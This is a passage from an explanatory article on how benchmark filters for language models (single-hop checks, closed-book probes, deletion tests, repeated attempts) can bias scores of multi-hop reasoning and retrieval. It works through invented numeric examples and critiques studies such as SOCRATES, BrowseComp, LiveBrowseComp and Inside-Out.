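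| Purpose | Collect successes and failures to study inside the model | Score how often the model combines facts it knows |
| Single-hop check | First fact for successes, both facts for failures | Both facts for every question |
| When a guessable question is dropped | Always | Only if the model also answered the full question correctly |
| Search of training text | No | Yes, before any model sees the questions |

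Balesni and colleagues later tested frontier models on the questions from Biran's dataset, with controls for some shortcuts. The models still did clearly better with a chain of thought than without one, although the difference may be shrinking as models grow. Balesni and colleagues caution that even correct answers without a chain of thought could be memorised, and the shortened versions of the questions can fail to detect an answer that a model has stored whole.

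### From answers to a score

Yang and colleagues turn the results of their five steps into latent composability. Let K be the number of questions for which the model knows both facts, and C the number of those that it answers correctly. Let D be the number of correct answers that step 5 discards, either because the model could guess them or because it wrote out the bridge entity. Then:

latent composability = (C − D) ÷ (K − D)

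In an invented test of 1,000 questions, the model knows both facts for 600 and answers 90 of those correctly, so its score without further filtering is 90/600, or 15%. Of those 90 answers, 40 are guessable and another 10 show the intermediate step, so D is 50 and the filtered score is 40/550, or 7.3%. The 50 discarded questions are subtracted from both the numerator and the denominator. If they were subtracted only from the numerator, the score would be 40/600, or 6.7%, which would count each discarded answer as a failure.

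Guessable questions made up only 4% of the questions in this example, but they accounted for 44% of the right answers to questions whose parts the model knew. When a model rarely succeeds, a few guessable questions can therefore make up a large share of its right answers.

### How the filters can bias the score

Unless a model answers every question correctly, C is smaller than K, so subtracting the same number from both makes the fraction smaller. The last step of the Yang procedure can therefore lower a score but never raise it. In the invented test, the score would have fallen to 7.3% even if the 50 discarded answers had been picked at random. A drop after filtering is therefore not by itself evidence that the model was using shortcuts. Some of the threefold difference between SOCRATES and its unfiltered counterpart may come from this arithmetic, since the unfiltered set was scored with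 the guessable answers included.

This happens because Yang and colleagues drop a guessable question only when the model also got the full question right. Wrong answers to guessable questions therefore stay in the denominator while right ones are removed. There is a case for keeping the wrong answers, since they earn no credit to remove. But suppose 60 of the full questions that the model got wrong in the invented test were also guessable. Dropping those too, as Biran and colleagues would, raises the result from 7.3% to 40/490, or 8.2%.

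The difference can be larger for a model that does well. Suppose a model knows the parts of 100 questions and combines them correctly 80% of the time, without guessing. Suppose also that 30 of the questions are guessable, but no easier or harder to reason through than the rest. The model gets 24 of those 30 right. If the filter drops only those 24, the model scores 56 out of 76, or 74%. If it drops all 30, the model scores 56 out of 70, which is its true rate of 80%.

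How much this bias matters depends on how often a model guesses correctly from the shortened question but gets the full one wrong. This could happen fairly easily. For example, a model may guess the United States as Olympic host when the question leaves out the person's name, but recall the wrong birth year, and so choose the wrong Games, when the name is included. SOCRATES was designed to avoid questions with easily guessed answers, so it should contain few such cases. Testers could also easily remove the bias by running the shortened versions of every question whose parts the model knows and dropping the guessable questions, regardless of how the model answered the full versions.

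The single-hop check may instead raise scores. A model is more likely to know both facts when the entities are famous, and famous entities appear in more documents, so the head entity and the answer are also more likely to have appeared together. If so, the questions that pass the check are more exposed to leakage than those it removes. The risk is greatest in a dataset like Biran's, which starts from well-documented bridge entities and has no corpus filter. For example, many web pages must mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono. In SOCRATES the corpus search removes most of these pairs, although it can still miss some that appeared together in the training data.

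Even without leakage, the single-hop check selects questions about facts the model has learned fairly well. The excluded questions concern more obscure entities, and the model might do worse on them even after learning the missing facts. A score of 15% on the selected questions therefore doesn't mean the model would combine facts 15% of the time if it knew the parts of all 1,000.

These arguments about how the procedure works don't establish the size of either bias, and there is no particular reason to expect the two to cancel out.

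### Comparing models on the same questions

Comparing two models' latent composability scores can be misleading because each model is scored on different questions. Suppose the model from the invented test, with 40 right out of 550 (7%), is the larger of two. The smaller model answers the parts correctly for far fewer questions, mostly about famous people, and gets 20 right out of 200 (10%). That makes it look better at combining facts, although the larger model does better on the 180 questions that count towards both scores, getting 27 right (15%) to the smaller one's 16 (9%). The larger model's overall score is lower only because it was also scored on 370 other questions and got just 13 of them right.

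Yang and colleagues call the score on the shared questions comparative latent composability. It is the fraction of those questions that a model answers correctly. A question is shared if every model in the comparison knows its parts and none had its answer discarded in step 5. The comparison that put GPT-4o ahead of GPT-4o mini used this score.

Keeping only the questions whose underlying facts the models know makes the test smaller. An early example is *ALCUNA* (Yin, Huang and Wan, 2023), a benchmark about made-up organisms derived from real species. The prompt describes the organism, but the multi-hop questions also require real biological facts that the model has to supply, such as what competes with the jaguar that eats the made-up animal. To compare four models fairly, Yin and colleagues first asked each model for the underlying real facts, then kept only the questions for which all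 four could recall them. This reduced the benchmark from 84,351 questions to 57,413. The multi-hop questions fell by 43%, from 15,353 to 8,757, while the rest fell by 29%. A larger drop is expected for multi-hop questions because a longer chain contains more facts that at least one of the models might not know.

Yin and colleagues warn that adding models will shrink the set further, but they expect the loss to be modest because later models should know more. This is reasonable for a filter that checks only knowledge, but less reassuring for comparative latent composability, which also drops a question for every model when any one of them guesses the answer, even if another had worked it out. Newer models may well guess better. Of the six models that Biran and colleagues tested, Llama 3 70B completed the most queries with a piece missing.

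SOCRATES would still have enough year questions after losing many of them. It has far fewer country questions, and filtering them for two or three models may leave too few to tell whether the models perform better than chance. The weakest model also strongly affects which questions remain. If it can recall only the most famous facts, the comparison covers only those, and the stronger models aren't tested on the obscure facts that distinguish them from weaker ones.

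Comparing models two at a time keeps more questions, but each pair then has its own set. If model A beats model B by five points on one set, and B beats model C by five points on another, A might not beat C by ten, or at all. Comparing all the models on one set avoids this, but that set has the fewest questions, and adding another model can change every model's score.

Another option is to choose facts that nearly every model already knows, as Ryan Greenblatt did for *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. All the models can then be tested on the same questions, and few questions have to be removed because a model lacks the facts. Anthropic's Opus 4 got 31% of the two-hop questions right and did better than the newer Opus 4.5. The difference can't come from scoring the two models on different questions, but it could still come partly from guessing, which using well-known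 facts doesn't prevent.

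## Removing questions the model answers before it gets the needed information

A closed-book filter asks the model the full question without the material the test will later supply, whereas the incomplete-question check removes part of the question itself. If the model answers correctly, testers drop the question, because a correct answer during the test would not show that the model had used the material.

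Suppose a test gives a model two web pages, one with Scarlett Johansson's date of birth and one listing the hosts of the Summer Olympics, and asks which country hosted the Games in the year she was born. If the model answers "the United States" before it sees either page, it can answer without them, so the filter removes the question. If it answers "South Korea", perhaps because it has the wrong birth year, 1988, the filter keeps the question. If the model then answers correctly after reading the pages, it probably used information from them.

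This filtering works only because the test gives the model something after the probe, usually a set of documents. It can also be a search tool, a fact that the model learns through further training or, as in *Composition Collapse*, permission to reason in writing.

A test of latent reasoning gives the model no information beyond the question and requires an immediate answer, just as the probe does. In the invented test of 1,000 questions from the previous section, the model knew both facts for 600 and answered 90 of the combined questions correctly. A closed-book filter would remove those 90 and leave 510 that the model gets wrong, so it would score zero. The filter would remove the 40 guessable answers, but also the 40 that had passed every check. A model that combined facts perfectly would have no questions left. Tests like SOCRATES therefore have to rely on shortened questions and corpus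 searches.

The probe should also match the test in every other respect, including how freely the model can reason. GPT-4o, for example, rarely got SOCRATES questions right when it answered immediately but nearly always did with a chain of thought. Suppose someone turned SOCRATES into a reading test and allowed only immediate answers in the probe, but gave the model both documents and room to reason in the test. The filter would keep more than nine tenths of the questions whose facts GPT-4o knows. GPT-4o would do very well on those questions, but it would have done nearly as well without the documents.

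### Filters in use

*RECON* (Arya, 2026) tests whether models can keep track of evidence in long case files about crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud. One type of question asks which conclusions still hold after new information, such as the discovery that a lab sample was contaminated. GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash first tried all 1,604 questions without the case files. Arya dropped the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of the three models answered correctly, leaving 1,414.

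The case files are invented, so the models can't have read about them in pretraining. They must have answered the 190 questions from the wording, from general knowledge of how such cases go, or by luck. Luck could explain a fair number. If every question had six options and all three models picked at random, at least two would answer correctly on 7.4% of the questions. The real share of lucky answers is probably lower, since the models could decline to answer and some questions offered no options.

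A later result suggests that few guessable questions remained. Some of the systems that Arya tested search the case file and show the model only the passages they find. These systems answered 20.6% of the questions correctly when the passages contained all the evidence, but only 1.3% when some of it was missing. The option to decline would also have lowered the second figure, but probably not to 1.3% if many of the questions could be answered without the evidence.

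The two-of-three rule keeps a question that only GPT-5.1 can answer, and GPT-5.1 is one of the models that Arya scores. Other benchmarks also keep questions that one model can answer. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, drops a multiple-choice question only if both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 get it right. *LitTraceQA* (2026), whose questions are about scientific papers, contains 3,080 questions that every model on its screening panel missed without the papers, and another 1,898 that one model answered. At least one model may therefore not need the papers for 38% of the questions. The questions are labeled, so a user who wants a stricter test can remove the 1,898.

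Wang (2025), in *Reasoning on Multiple Needles In A Haystack*, filters questions separately for each model, keeping a question only if the model gets it wrong without the supporting documents and also gets it right with them. This left 594 questions for GPT-4o. Wang then added more and more irrelevant text around the documents. The extra text hardly seemed to hurt the six models tested on the unfiltered questions, but on the filtered ones accuracy fell clearly for all six, and faster for the open models than for the commercial ones.

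Remembered answers can hide some of the harm from longer text. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 40 of 100 questions and gets them right however long the text is. Of the other 60, it gets 57 right with a short text and 36 with a long one. Its overall accuracy falls from 97% to 76%, but its accuracy on the questions where it has to read falls from 95% to 60%. Some of the fall in Wang's results may come from the selection itself, since the model had just answered every selected question correctly. But that would mostly affect the first step away from the original documents, and accuracy kept falling as the text grew. Wang found that the documents' position in the text and the distance between them made little difference. Models wrote shorter reasoning when the text was longer, and accuracy fell along with the length of the reasoning.

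Researchers have used the same filter on questions about pictures. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of SOCRATIC QUESTIONING*, found that GPT-3 scored 35.9% on one set of these questions without any pictures, so they replaced each picture with a black rectangle and kept only the questions that models then missed. *DR Pixel* (2026) uses a stricter version, keeping a question about a figure or table in a paper only if a model fails it after four rounds of searching the paper's text.

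### Changing the question as well

A model may fail to recall an answer without the documents but still rely on a partial memory of it when it has them. *LASTINGBENCH* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) checks for this with two further tests. It examines several reading benchmarks, including the three that Tao and colleagues later audited. Without any documents, GPT-4o gave exactly the expected answer to 41% of the questions in HotpotQA, 35% in 2WikiMultiHopQA and 27% in MuSiQue.

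For the first extra test, Fang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each question without changing its meaning. A model that understands the documents should do about as well on the new wording. Qwen3-8B fell from 83% to 50% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which they take as a sign of memorisation. But on the same set, Phi-4 rose from 63% to 80% and Claude 3 Haiku from 60% to 70%. Memorising the original wording can't explain a rise, so the rewording must have made some questions easier, and it may have made others harder.

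In the second test, they changed each question so that it contradicted the original, left the documents alone and allowed the model to say "I don't know". Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the altered HotpotQA questions, compared with 18% for GPT-4o and 13% for DeepSeek-V3. This is stronger evidence of memorisation than the rewording test, because the original answer no longer fits the question. But the documents still contain that answer, so a model that misses the change in the question and picks the most prominent name from the documents would make the same mistake without having memorised anything.

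Fang and colleagues flag a question if any one of the three tests is positive. When they tested DeepSeek-R1, the share of questions flagged ranged from 61% on MuSiQue to 81% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. These shares probably overestimate leakage, since an ordinary mistake on a reworded question is enough to flag it.

Fang and colleagues kept the flagged questions but rewrote the passage that gives each answer to support a different, false one, so that a model working from memory would be wrong. Most models' scores then fell, with the largest drop, 30%, for DeepSeek-V3 on HotpotQA. Here too, reliance on memory may not fully explain the drop. Fang and colleagues wrote several false versions of each passage and chose the one that, by their measure, most contradicted the model's stored knowledge. When they used a random false answer instead, scores fell by less. A memorized answer is wrong in both cases,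 so the extra drop probably occurs because models are less likely to follow text that strongly contradicts their stored knowledge.

### How BrowseComp's filter expired

A closed-book filter identifies what particular models didn't know when they were tested, and BrowseComp shows how quickly that can go out of date. Its 1,266 questions, released in 2025, take a lot of web searching to answer but have short answers that are easy to check. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the benchmark's creators confirmed that the models of the time could not solve the questions. They tested ChatGPT with and without web browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web over many steps.

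In May 2026, *LiveBrowseComp* reported that one model, MiniMax M2.5, could answer 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without tools. Most of the other models tested answered between 20 and 26%. These figures count a question as answered if any of four attempts was right, and the prompt told models to make their best guess when unsure. Arya's closed-book prompt told models to decline if they weren't confident, so filtering with it would leave more half-remembered questions in a test. With tools and the same four attempts, MiniMax M2.5 answered 73%, so its score without tools was about three fifths of its score with them.

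Some of the questions might also have failed the original screening if models had been given four guesses each, but the change is too large for that alone to be a likely explanation. Newer models have learned more, and BrowseComp asks about fixed facts, such as which institution held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. The questions and answers may also have got into training data. When the AI company Reflection collected search questions to train its own model, it had to block datasets, papers and blogs that gave away the answers, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It also dropped questions that a model could answer without searching. Which explanation is right doesn't matter for filtering, because in both cases the question no longer requires a search.

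In the closed-book test, the researchers switched off DeepSeek V4 Pro's written thinking but let several other models think before answering. DeepSeek's score of 20.4% is therefore probably too low, and part of its 49.4-point gain with tools may come from being able to reason over several steps.

### Searching with the evidence removed

A model that already knows an answer may not rely on that knowledge when it can search. *LiveBrowseComp* investigates this using a version of BrowseComp that has a fixed set of documents instead of the live web. The researchers deleted every document that supported the right answer and kept the irrelevant and misleading ones, so the models could search as usual but could not find anything to confirm the answer.

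All six models did worse than they had with no search at all. On average they fell from 26.1% to 6.2%.

| Model | No tools, BrowseComp-Plus | Search with evidence removed | Normal search, BrowseComp | Normal search, LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 62.4% | 31.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 61.4% | 38.3% |
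| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 59.0% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 60.6% | 30.5% |

(The first two columns of scores count a question as answered if any of four attempts was right. The last two average over the four attempts.)

The researchers conclude that models mostly use search to confirm guesses they have already made, and struggle to proceed when they find no confirmation. They also traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. More than half the time, it came from the model's own reasoning rather than a page it had found. Even when a model found a document that supported the right answer, it used that document less than a third of the time.

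The fall to 6.2% may have a simpler explanation, though. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to their best guess, while the standard search prompt told them to cross-check information across credible sources. A model that follows both instructions will give its guess in the first test and abandon it in the second after finding no support for it, which is sensible for a research tool. The misleading documents will also have led some models to wrong answers. A fairer comparison would use the same instructions about guessing in both conditions. Starting a search from one's own hypothesis isn't necessarily a bad strategy either, and people often do it. So the experiment shows that models often drop a right answer they can't confirm, but it's weaker evidence about where their right answers come from in an ordinary search.

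### A new set of questions, and its own expiry date

The researchers then wrote 335 new questions, each of which depends on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. They started from constantly updated databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes, and left out events that had attracted wide attention. Annotators wrote the questions by hand. Reviewers dropped a question if any of three people could solve it by web search within 30 minutes, or if they could find older pages to replace all the recent ones.

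Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, the 11 models tested scored between 28.0 and 43.2%, compared with 51.4 to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's summary gives the typical drop as 25 to 40 points, but the drops in its table range from 14 to 36. Some models also changed rank. DeepSeek V3.2 was last of the 11 on BrowseComp, where GLM 5.1 led the open models, but it beat GLM 5.1 on the new questions.

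The researchers attribute the lower scores to the loss of remembered answers, not to harder questions. Their main evidence is that human searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This control is useful but not conclusive, because the new questions could be equally hard for people but harder for a model, for example if the model's search service is slow to index obscure new pages. The researchers used only one search service.

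The scores in the table also fit the memory explanation only loosely. MiniMax M2.5 could answer about twice as many questions without searching as the other models could, so if remembered answers were raising the BrowseComp scores, it should have lost far more points than they did. It had the lowest score on the new set, but it lost 32 points, compared with 34 for GLM 5.1 and about 30 for both Kimi models. Memory probably explains some of the drop, but something else must be making the new questions harder for all of them.

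The new set clearly worked as a closed-book filter for the models of May 2026, but it will stop working, as BrowseComp's filter did. By December 2026 the facts behind the questions were more than six months old, and the researchers have put the questions online, where they may end up in training data. The researchers acknowledge that replacing them takes a lot of skilled human work. Rerunning the closed-book probe on each new model and reporting which questions it can now answer takes much less work, and without this check, that model's score on any filtered benchmark is hard to interpret. RECON should last longer because models won't learn its invented case files from the news, though they could still learn them from the published benchmark or get better at guessing.

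### When the model knows only one of the facts

A closed-book filter tests the model with all the documents withheld, so it misses questions for which the model needs only some of them. Suppose a question asks who hosted the Olympics in the year Johansson was born, and the model can name the 1984 host from memory but can't give Johansson's birth year. It fails the closed-book probe, so the filter keeps the question. Given both web pages, the model can get the year from the first and answer without the second, but its correct answer still counts as combining two documents.

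One sample question in *LiveBrowseComp* has a similar weakness. It describes a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and an older, slightly more severe flaw in an email marketing tool. The model must give the year the older flaw dates from, which is 2020. The question includes a few details about the older flaw, so a model that recognises it from those details, or finds it by searching for them, can answer without the recent fact.

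Tao and colleagues' deletion test can detect such cases because it removes the evidence for one step at a time. In the Johansson example, removing the page with her birth date would make the answer wrong but removing the list of hosts would not, so the question would have a Behavioral Necessity Rate of 50%. The MuSiQue average of 27.4% means that a typical right answer there depended on even less of the evidence.

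The nine models that Fang and colleagues tested answered between 7 and 27% of MuSiQue questions without documents, so a closed-book filter would have removed about a quarter of the questions at most. Together with the deletion results, this suggests that many of the questions it kept would not have needed all of their documents. The comparison is rough because Tao and colleagues tested newer models, which may remember more whole answers, and didn't remove questions that the models could answer closed-book. Running the deletion test only on questions that had passed a closed-book filter would show directly how much the filter misses.

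Tao and colleagues also rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to make every step necessary, which raised the rate to 94.4%. With all the evidence, the models still answered 68.5 to 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly. Deleting irrelevant text of similar length spoiled only 7 to 10% of their right answers, so a general sensitivity to deletions can't explain much of the increase.

They made the changes in stages on a smaller set of 73 questions, and the results help to separate memory from other shortcuts:

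| Version of the questions | Average Behavioral Necessity Rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 23.3% |
| Invented names, with some facts split into two statements | 57.9% |
| The same, plus one of two kinds of false trail | 85.2% or 86.8% |
| The same, plus both kinds | 91.3% |

The share of deletions that changed the answer more than doubled when Tao and colleagues introduced invented names, which stop a model from filling in a missing step from memory. Splitting the facts may also have contributed. Even so, about 42% of deletions left the answer intact, probably because the remaining text gave it away. If a question asks which museum displays a manuscript and the documents mention only one museum, a model can name it without finding out which manuscript is meant. The false trails add a second manuscript in a second museum, so the model has to follow the steps to choose between them. A closed-book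 filter can't detect this shortcut, because the clue is in the documents it withholds.

In tests with a search tool, developers can also guard against another shortcut, where one search finds the whole answer. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) describes filters that begin with a closed-book probe. They then keep a question only if a search for its full text doesn't find the answer and a targeted search for each step succeeds. These searches check that the steps are separate and that a model can find the fact each one needs, but a model that already knows one of the facts can still skip the search for it.

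Testers could turn the deletion test into a filter by withholding one document at a time and dropping any question that the model still answers. Tao and colleagues instead fixed their set of questions first and then ran the deletions to measure the result. This deletion filter would need two probes for each two-hop question, while a closed-book filter needs one. At rates as low as those on the standard benchmarks, the deletion filter would probably remove most of the existing questions.

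## What a failed probe does and does not prove

A closed-book filter keeps a question when a model fails to answer it, on the assumption that the model doesn't have the answer. The single-hop check relies on the same inference when it drops a question because the model missed one of the facts the question requires. But a model can also fail on a fact it has stored, because of an unlucky sample, awkward wording or too little reasoning before the answer.

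### How many attempts a filter needs

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose a model gives a stored answer with probability p on each attempt, and the filter drops a question if any of N attempts is right. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the question passes the filter is:

chance of passing = (1 − p)^N

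For p = 0.1, this is 90% with one attempt, 31% with 11 and 3% with 33.

One round of probing can miss answers that a model recalls fairly often, and these can inflate its test score. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. The model has stored the answers to 300 of them, recalls each one half the time, and never guesses any of the other 700 correctly. Asking each question once and removing those the model gets right will remove about 150 leaked questions and leave about 150 among the remaining 850. If testers ask those 850 again, the model will get about 75 right (8.8%) without any reasoning. Testers who assume that filtering reduced the closed-book score to zero will credit those 75 answers to the ability being tested. A second round of filtering would roughly halve the number of recalled answers, to about 38 out of 775 (4.8%).

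A filter is least effective when the model recalls an answer rarely enough for the question to pass but often enough to score. The chance that a leaked question passes and the model then answers it correctly is p(1 − p)^N, which is highest at p = 1/(N + 1). With one attempt, the peak is at p = 0.5, so the example above is the worst case. With 11 attempts, the peak is at p = 1/12, where only about 3% of leaked questions would both pass and be answered correctly. That would give about 10 correct answers from the 300 leaked questions, instead of 75.

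Real attempts violate this calculation's assumption of independence because they usually share one prompt. If its wording steers the model to the wrong answer, it will tend to do so every time. Suppose the wording lets the model recall the leaked answer 20% of the time for half of the questions and never for the other half, for an average of 10%. Then 54% of the leaked questions pass 11 attempts, compared with 31% if the attempts were independent, and 50% pass 33 attempts, compared with 3%. The model may still recall the blocked answers when the real test uses different wording. Adding models to the filter helps less than it seems to if they trained on similar text and so miss the same questions. If testers turn off the randomness, repeating the same prompt adds almost no information.

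### Facts that models hold but rarely produce

Some answers are almost impossible to draw out by repetition. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking for example who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a simple classifier, on other questions, to judge from a model's internal state whether a proposed answer was right. For each question they paired every right answer with every wrong one and measured:

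knowledge = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

The classifier detected more knowledge than any score based on the model's output probabilities did. The relative difference averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced the listed answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The classifier still ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones. For 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked the listed answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it.

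Some of this may not be knowledge, since a classifier could also rank an answer first because it suits the question (a bus company for a question about a bus). But if the models do hold these answers, no practical number of attempts will reveal them. Missing them does little harm when the test asks its questions the same way as the filter, because the model will hardly ever produce them there either. It matters when the test makes recall easier, by listing options or supplying a document that mentions the right name. When Gekhman and colleagues let the classifier choose among the sampled answers, it was right 23.7% of the time. Adding the right answer to the samples wherever it was missing raised that to 32.0%.

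Larger models show a similar gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply the answer after reading the original passage up to the point where it appears. They counted it as known if the model could usually answer both a direct question and its reverse, each asked in two wordings, without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third without thinking first. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts they could not otherwise recall. A filter that forbids thinking will therefore pass many questions that the model can answer from memory once the test allows thinking.

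These failure rates are higher than they would be with a typical filter, because the models also had to answer reversed questions. On ordinary questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored. The estimated share of stored facts may also be too high, since a passage can help a model infer an answer, although Calderon and colleagues tried to choose answers that were hard to guess.

Obscurity made recall much harder but had little effect on storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. On these figures, about six in seven failures on the obscure facts involved a fact the model had stored.

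A model may fail a test question that it has seen. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) looked for leaked questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It flagged a question if a model could reproduce at least one of the answer options almost word for word. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 51% of its flagged questions correctly, Qwen2.5 7B 64% and GPT-4o 87%. Some of the flags were false alarms, especially for stock options such as "True" and "False", and the leaked text may not have included the answers. Even so, a filter that kept the questions Llama failed would have kept about half of those whose options Llama could partly recite.

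### Checking a failure filter against the training data

Ye and colleagues studied OLMo 2 models, whose training text they could search. They wrote four-option questions from passages in that text and counted how often each entity appeared in it. The 7-billion-parameter model was right 54% of the time on entities that appeared exactly once and 87% of the time on the most frequent ones. Ye and colleagues contrast the 54% with a score of 84% for a classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input, and conclude that the model encodes rare facts it fails to express.

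The 84% is the average probability that the classifier gave to correct answers, not the share of facts it got right, so the two numbers measure different things. The 84% also means little without the average probability given to wrong answers. A second classifier, which scored all four options and picked the highest, allows a fairer comparison. It was right for 76% of the rare facts, which reduces the gap from about 30 points to 22. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was only 11 points.

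Some of that 76% may not come from stored facts either. The second classifier also picked the right option for 53% of questions about events after March 2025, which the training text should not have covered. It presumably used other cues, such as which option best suited the topic, and similar cues could have helped it with the rare facts.

Ye and colleagues also filtered the questions about recent events, keeping only those that models failed. They took the questions from Wikipedia articles on current events and from RealTimeQA, a set of news questions. They turned each one into an open question and gave it to models of three sizes, 11 times each. If any of the 33 answers was right, they dropped the question. They then gave the remaining questions to the same models with the four answer options restored.

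| OLMo 2 model | Rare facts, model's answer | Rare facts, second classifier | Current events, unfiltered | Current events, filtered | RealTimeQA, unfiltered | RealTimeQA, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 53.6% | 75.7% | 47.5% | 32.9% | 24.6% | 33.9% |
| 13B | 60.9% | 77.5% | 52.6% | 36.4% | 32.0% | 38.2% |
| 32B | 68.2% | 79.4% | 60.5% | 43.8% | 41.8% | 43.6% |

The models scored between 33 and 44% on the filtered questions, while random guessing would give 25%. The top score is what a model would get if it knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest. Given the dates, the models were probably not remembering the answers. They may have ruled out unlikely options or made inferences from older knowledge. Clearly, 33 failures on the open version did not mean that a model had no knowledge that could help it answer.

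Ye and colleagues warn that their filter selects questions that these models fail, so the filtered set "may not be representative of all temporally unseen questions". They also report results without the filter, which lowered scores on the unseen current-events questions by 15 to 17 points. The largest model scored 80% on questions from web text in its training data. Its score on the unseen questions was 36 points lower with the filter, but only 20 points lower without it. Because they filtered only the unseen questions, nearly half of the 36-point gap comes from the selection.

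RealTimeQA scores, by contrast, were higher after filtering, which is odd because the filter removes questions that at least one model could answer. The filtered and unfiltered sets may differ in some other way that the paper doesn't explain, so I would rely less on that comparison.

### Changing the wording

Small changes to a prompt can make a model pass a probe it had failed. When Ye and colleagues put five worked examples before each question, the smallest OLMo 2 model's score on the rare facts rose from 54 to 63%. The largest model's score did not improve, so the smallest had probably been missing some questions because of the task's format.

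The wording of the answers also affects the result. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), replacing only the correct option with its highest-scoring paraphrase raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by about 8% for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 14% for models with 3 and 8 billion. The higher accuracy probably overstates how much the models knew, because the right answer had several chances to score well and each wrong option had only one. The models also failed some multiple-choice questions that they had answered correctly in open form, so multiple choice is not always the easier format, although it made the filtered questions in the OLMo 2 experiment easier.

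The effect is much larger when a prompt contains a passage that contradicts what a model has memorised. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compares five templates across 31 models. With a standard question-and-answer template, a 14-billion-parameter model never gave the memorised answer and a 32-billion-parameter model gave it 2% of the time. With a template labelled "of course", both gave it about 95% of the time. This tests which source a model follows, not whether it can recall a fact unaided. But it is a serious problem for tests that plant a false answer in a document to catch models relying on memory, because the same model could pass or fail depending on the template.

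However, Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. One version of each question reused phrases from the source text and the other was a conversational rewording, but both had to be unambiguous, which may explain some of the difference. They also compared overall success rates, but a filter depends on individual questions. If one wording makes a model miss 100 facts and another makes it miss a different 100, the overall rates are identical, but the two wordings would filter out different questions. Several clear wordings are therefore likely to catch more leaked answers than the same number of attempts with one wording.

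### When a right answer removes a good question

More attempts also give a model more chances to guess. Suppose it has a 2% chance of guessing the answer to a sound question on each try:

| Attempts | Leaked question, recalled 10% of the time: chance of passing | Sound question, guessed 2% of the time: chance of removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2% |
| 11 | 31% | 20% |
| 33 | 3% | 49% |

With 33 attempts, the filter catches nearly all the leaked questions but also removes half of the sound ones. With four-option multiple-choice questions, random guessing alone would remove 96% of the sound ones within 11 attempts. This is a good reason to filter with open questions, as Ye and colleagues did.

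Testers could instead drop a question only if the model gets it right at least three times out of 11. This would remove 0.1% of the sound questions in the table and 97% of the leaked questions that the model recalls half the time, but only 9% of those it recalls 10% of the time. The best threshold depends on whether losing sound questions or keeping leaked ones would harm the test more.

Hidayat and colleagues measured both kinds of error by deliberately training a model on test questions. They chose 600 MMLU questions that the model had got wrong, trained it on 300 of them for ten passes, and then tried to tell the two halves apart. One of their methods, a version of the incomplete-question check, keeps the answer options but only the last seven words of the question. Across four models, it flagged 41 to 71% of the questions the model had trained on. By my calculation from their precision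 figures, it also flagged 21 to 37% of the others, about what guessing among four options would produce. So a model can fail the shortened question even after ten passes of training on the full one, and it can also pass without that training.

A model may also work out an answer that it never stored. For example, Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model asked where the band Oasis first played might reason that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. They found that thinking produced right answers for up to 20% of the facts that a model had not stored, though their passage test may have missed some facts that the model had stored. A closed-book filter that allows thinking would drop these questions. Dropping them suits a reading test, but a test of reasoning would lose some of the questions that the model answered correctly by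 reasoning.

### Harder questions and unfair comparisons

Even a filter that makes few errors of either kind changes what the test measures. The remaining questions are harder on average, and some only seem hard because they are flawed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key, and a model answers 90% of the other 980 correctly. The filter removes 882 questions and leaves 118, including all 20 with a wrong key, so the share of questions with wrong keys rises from 2% to 17%.

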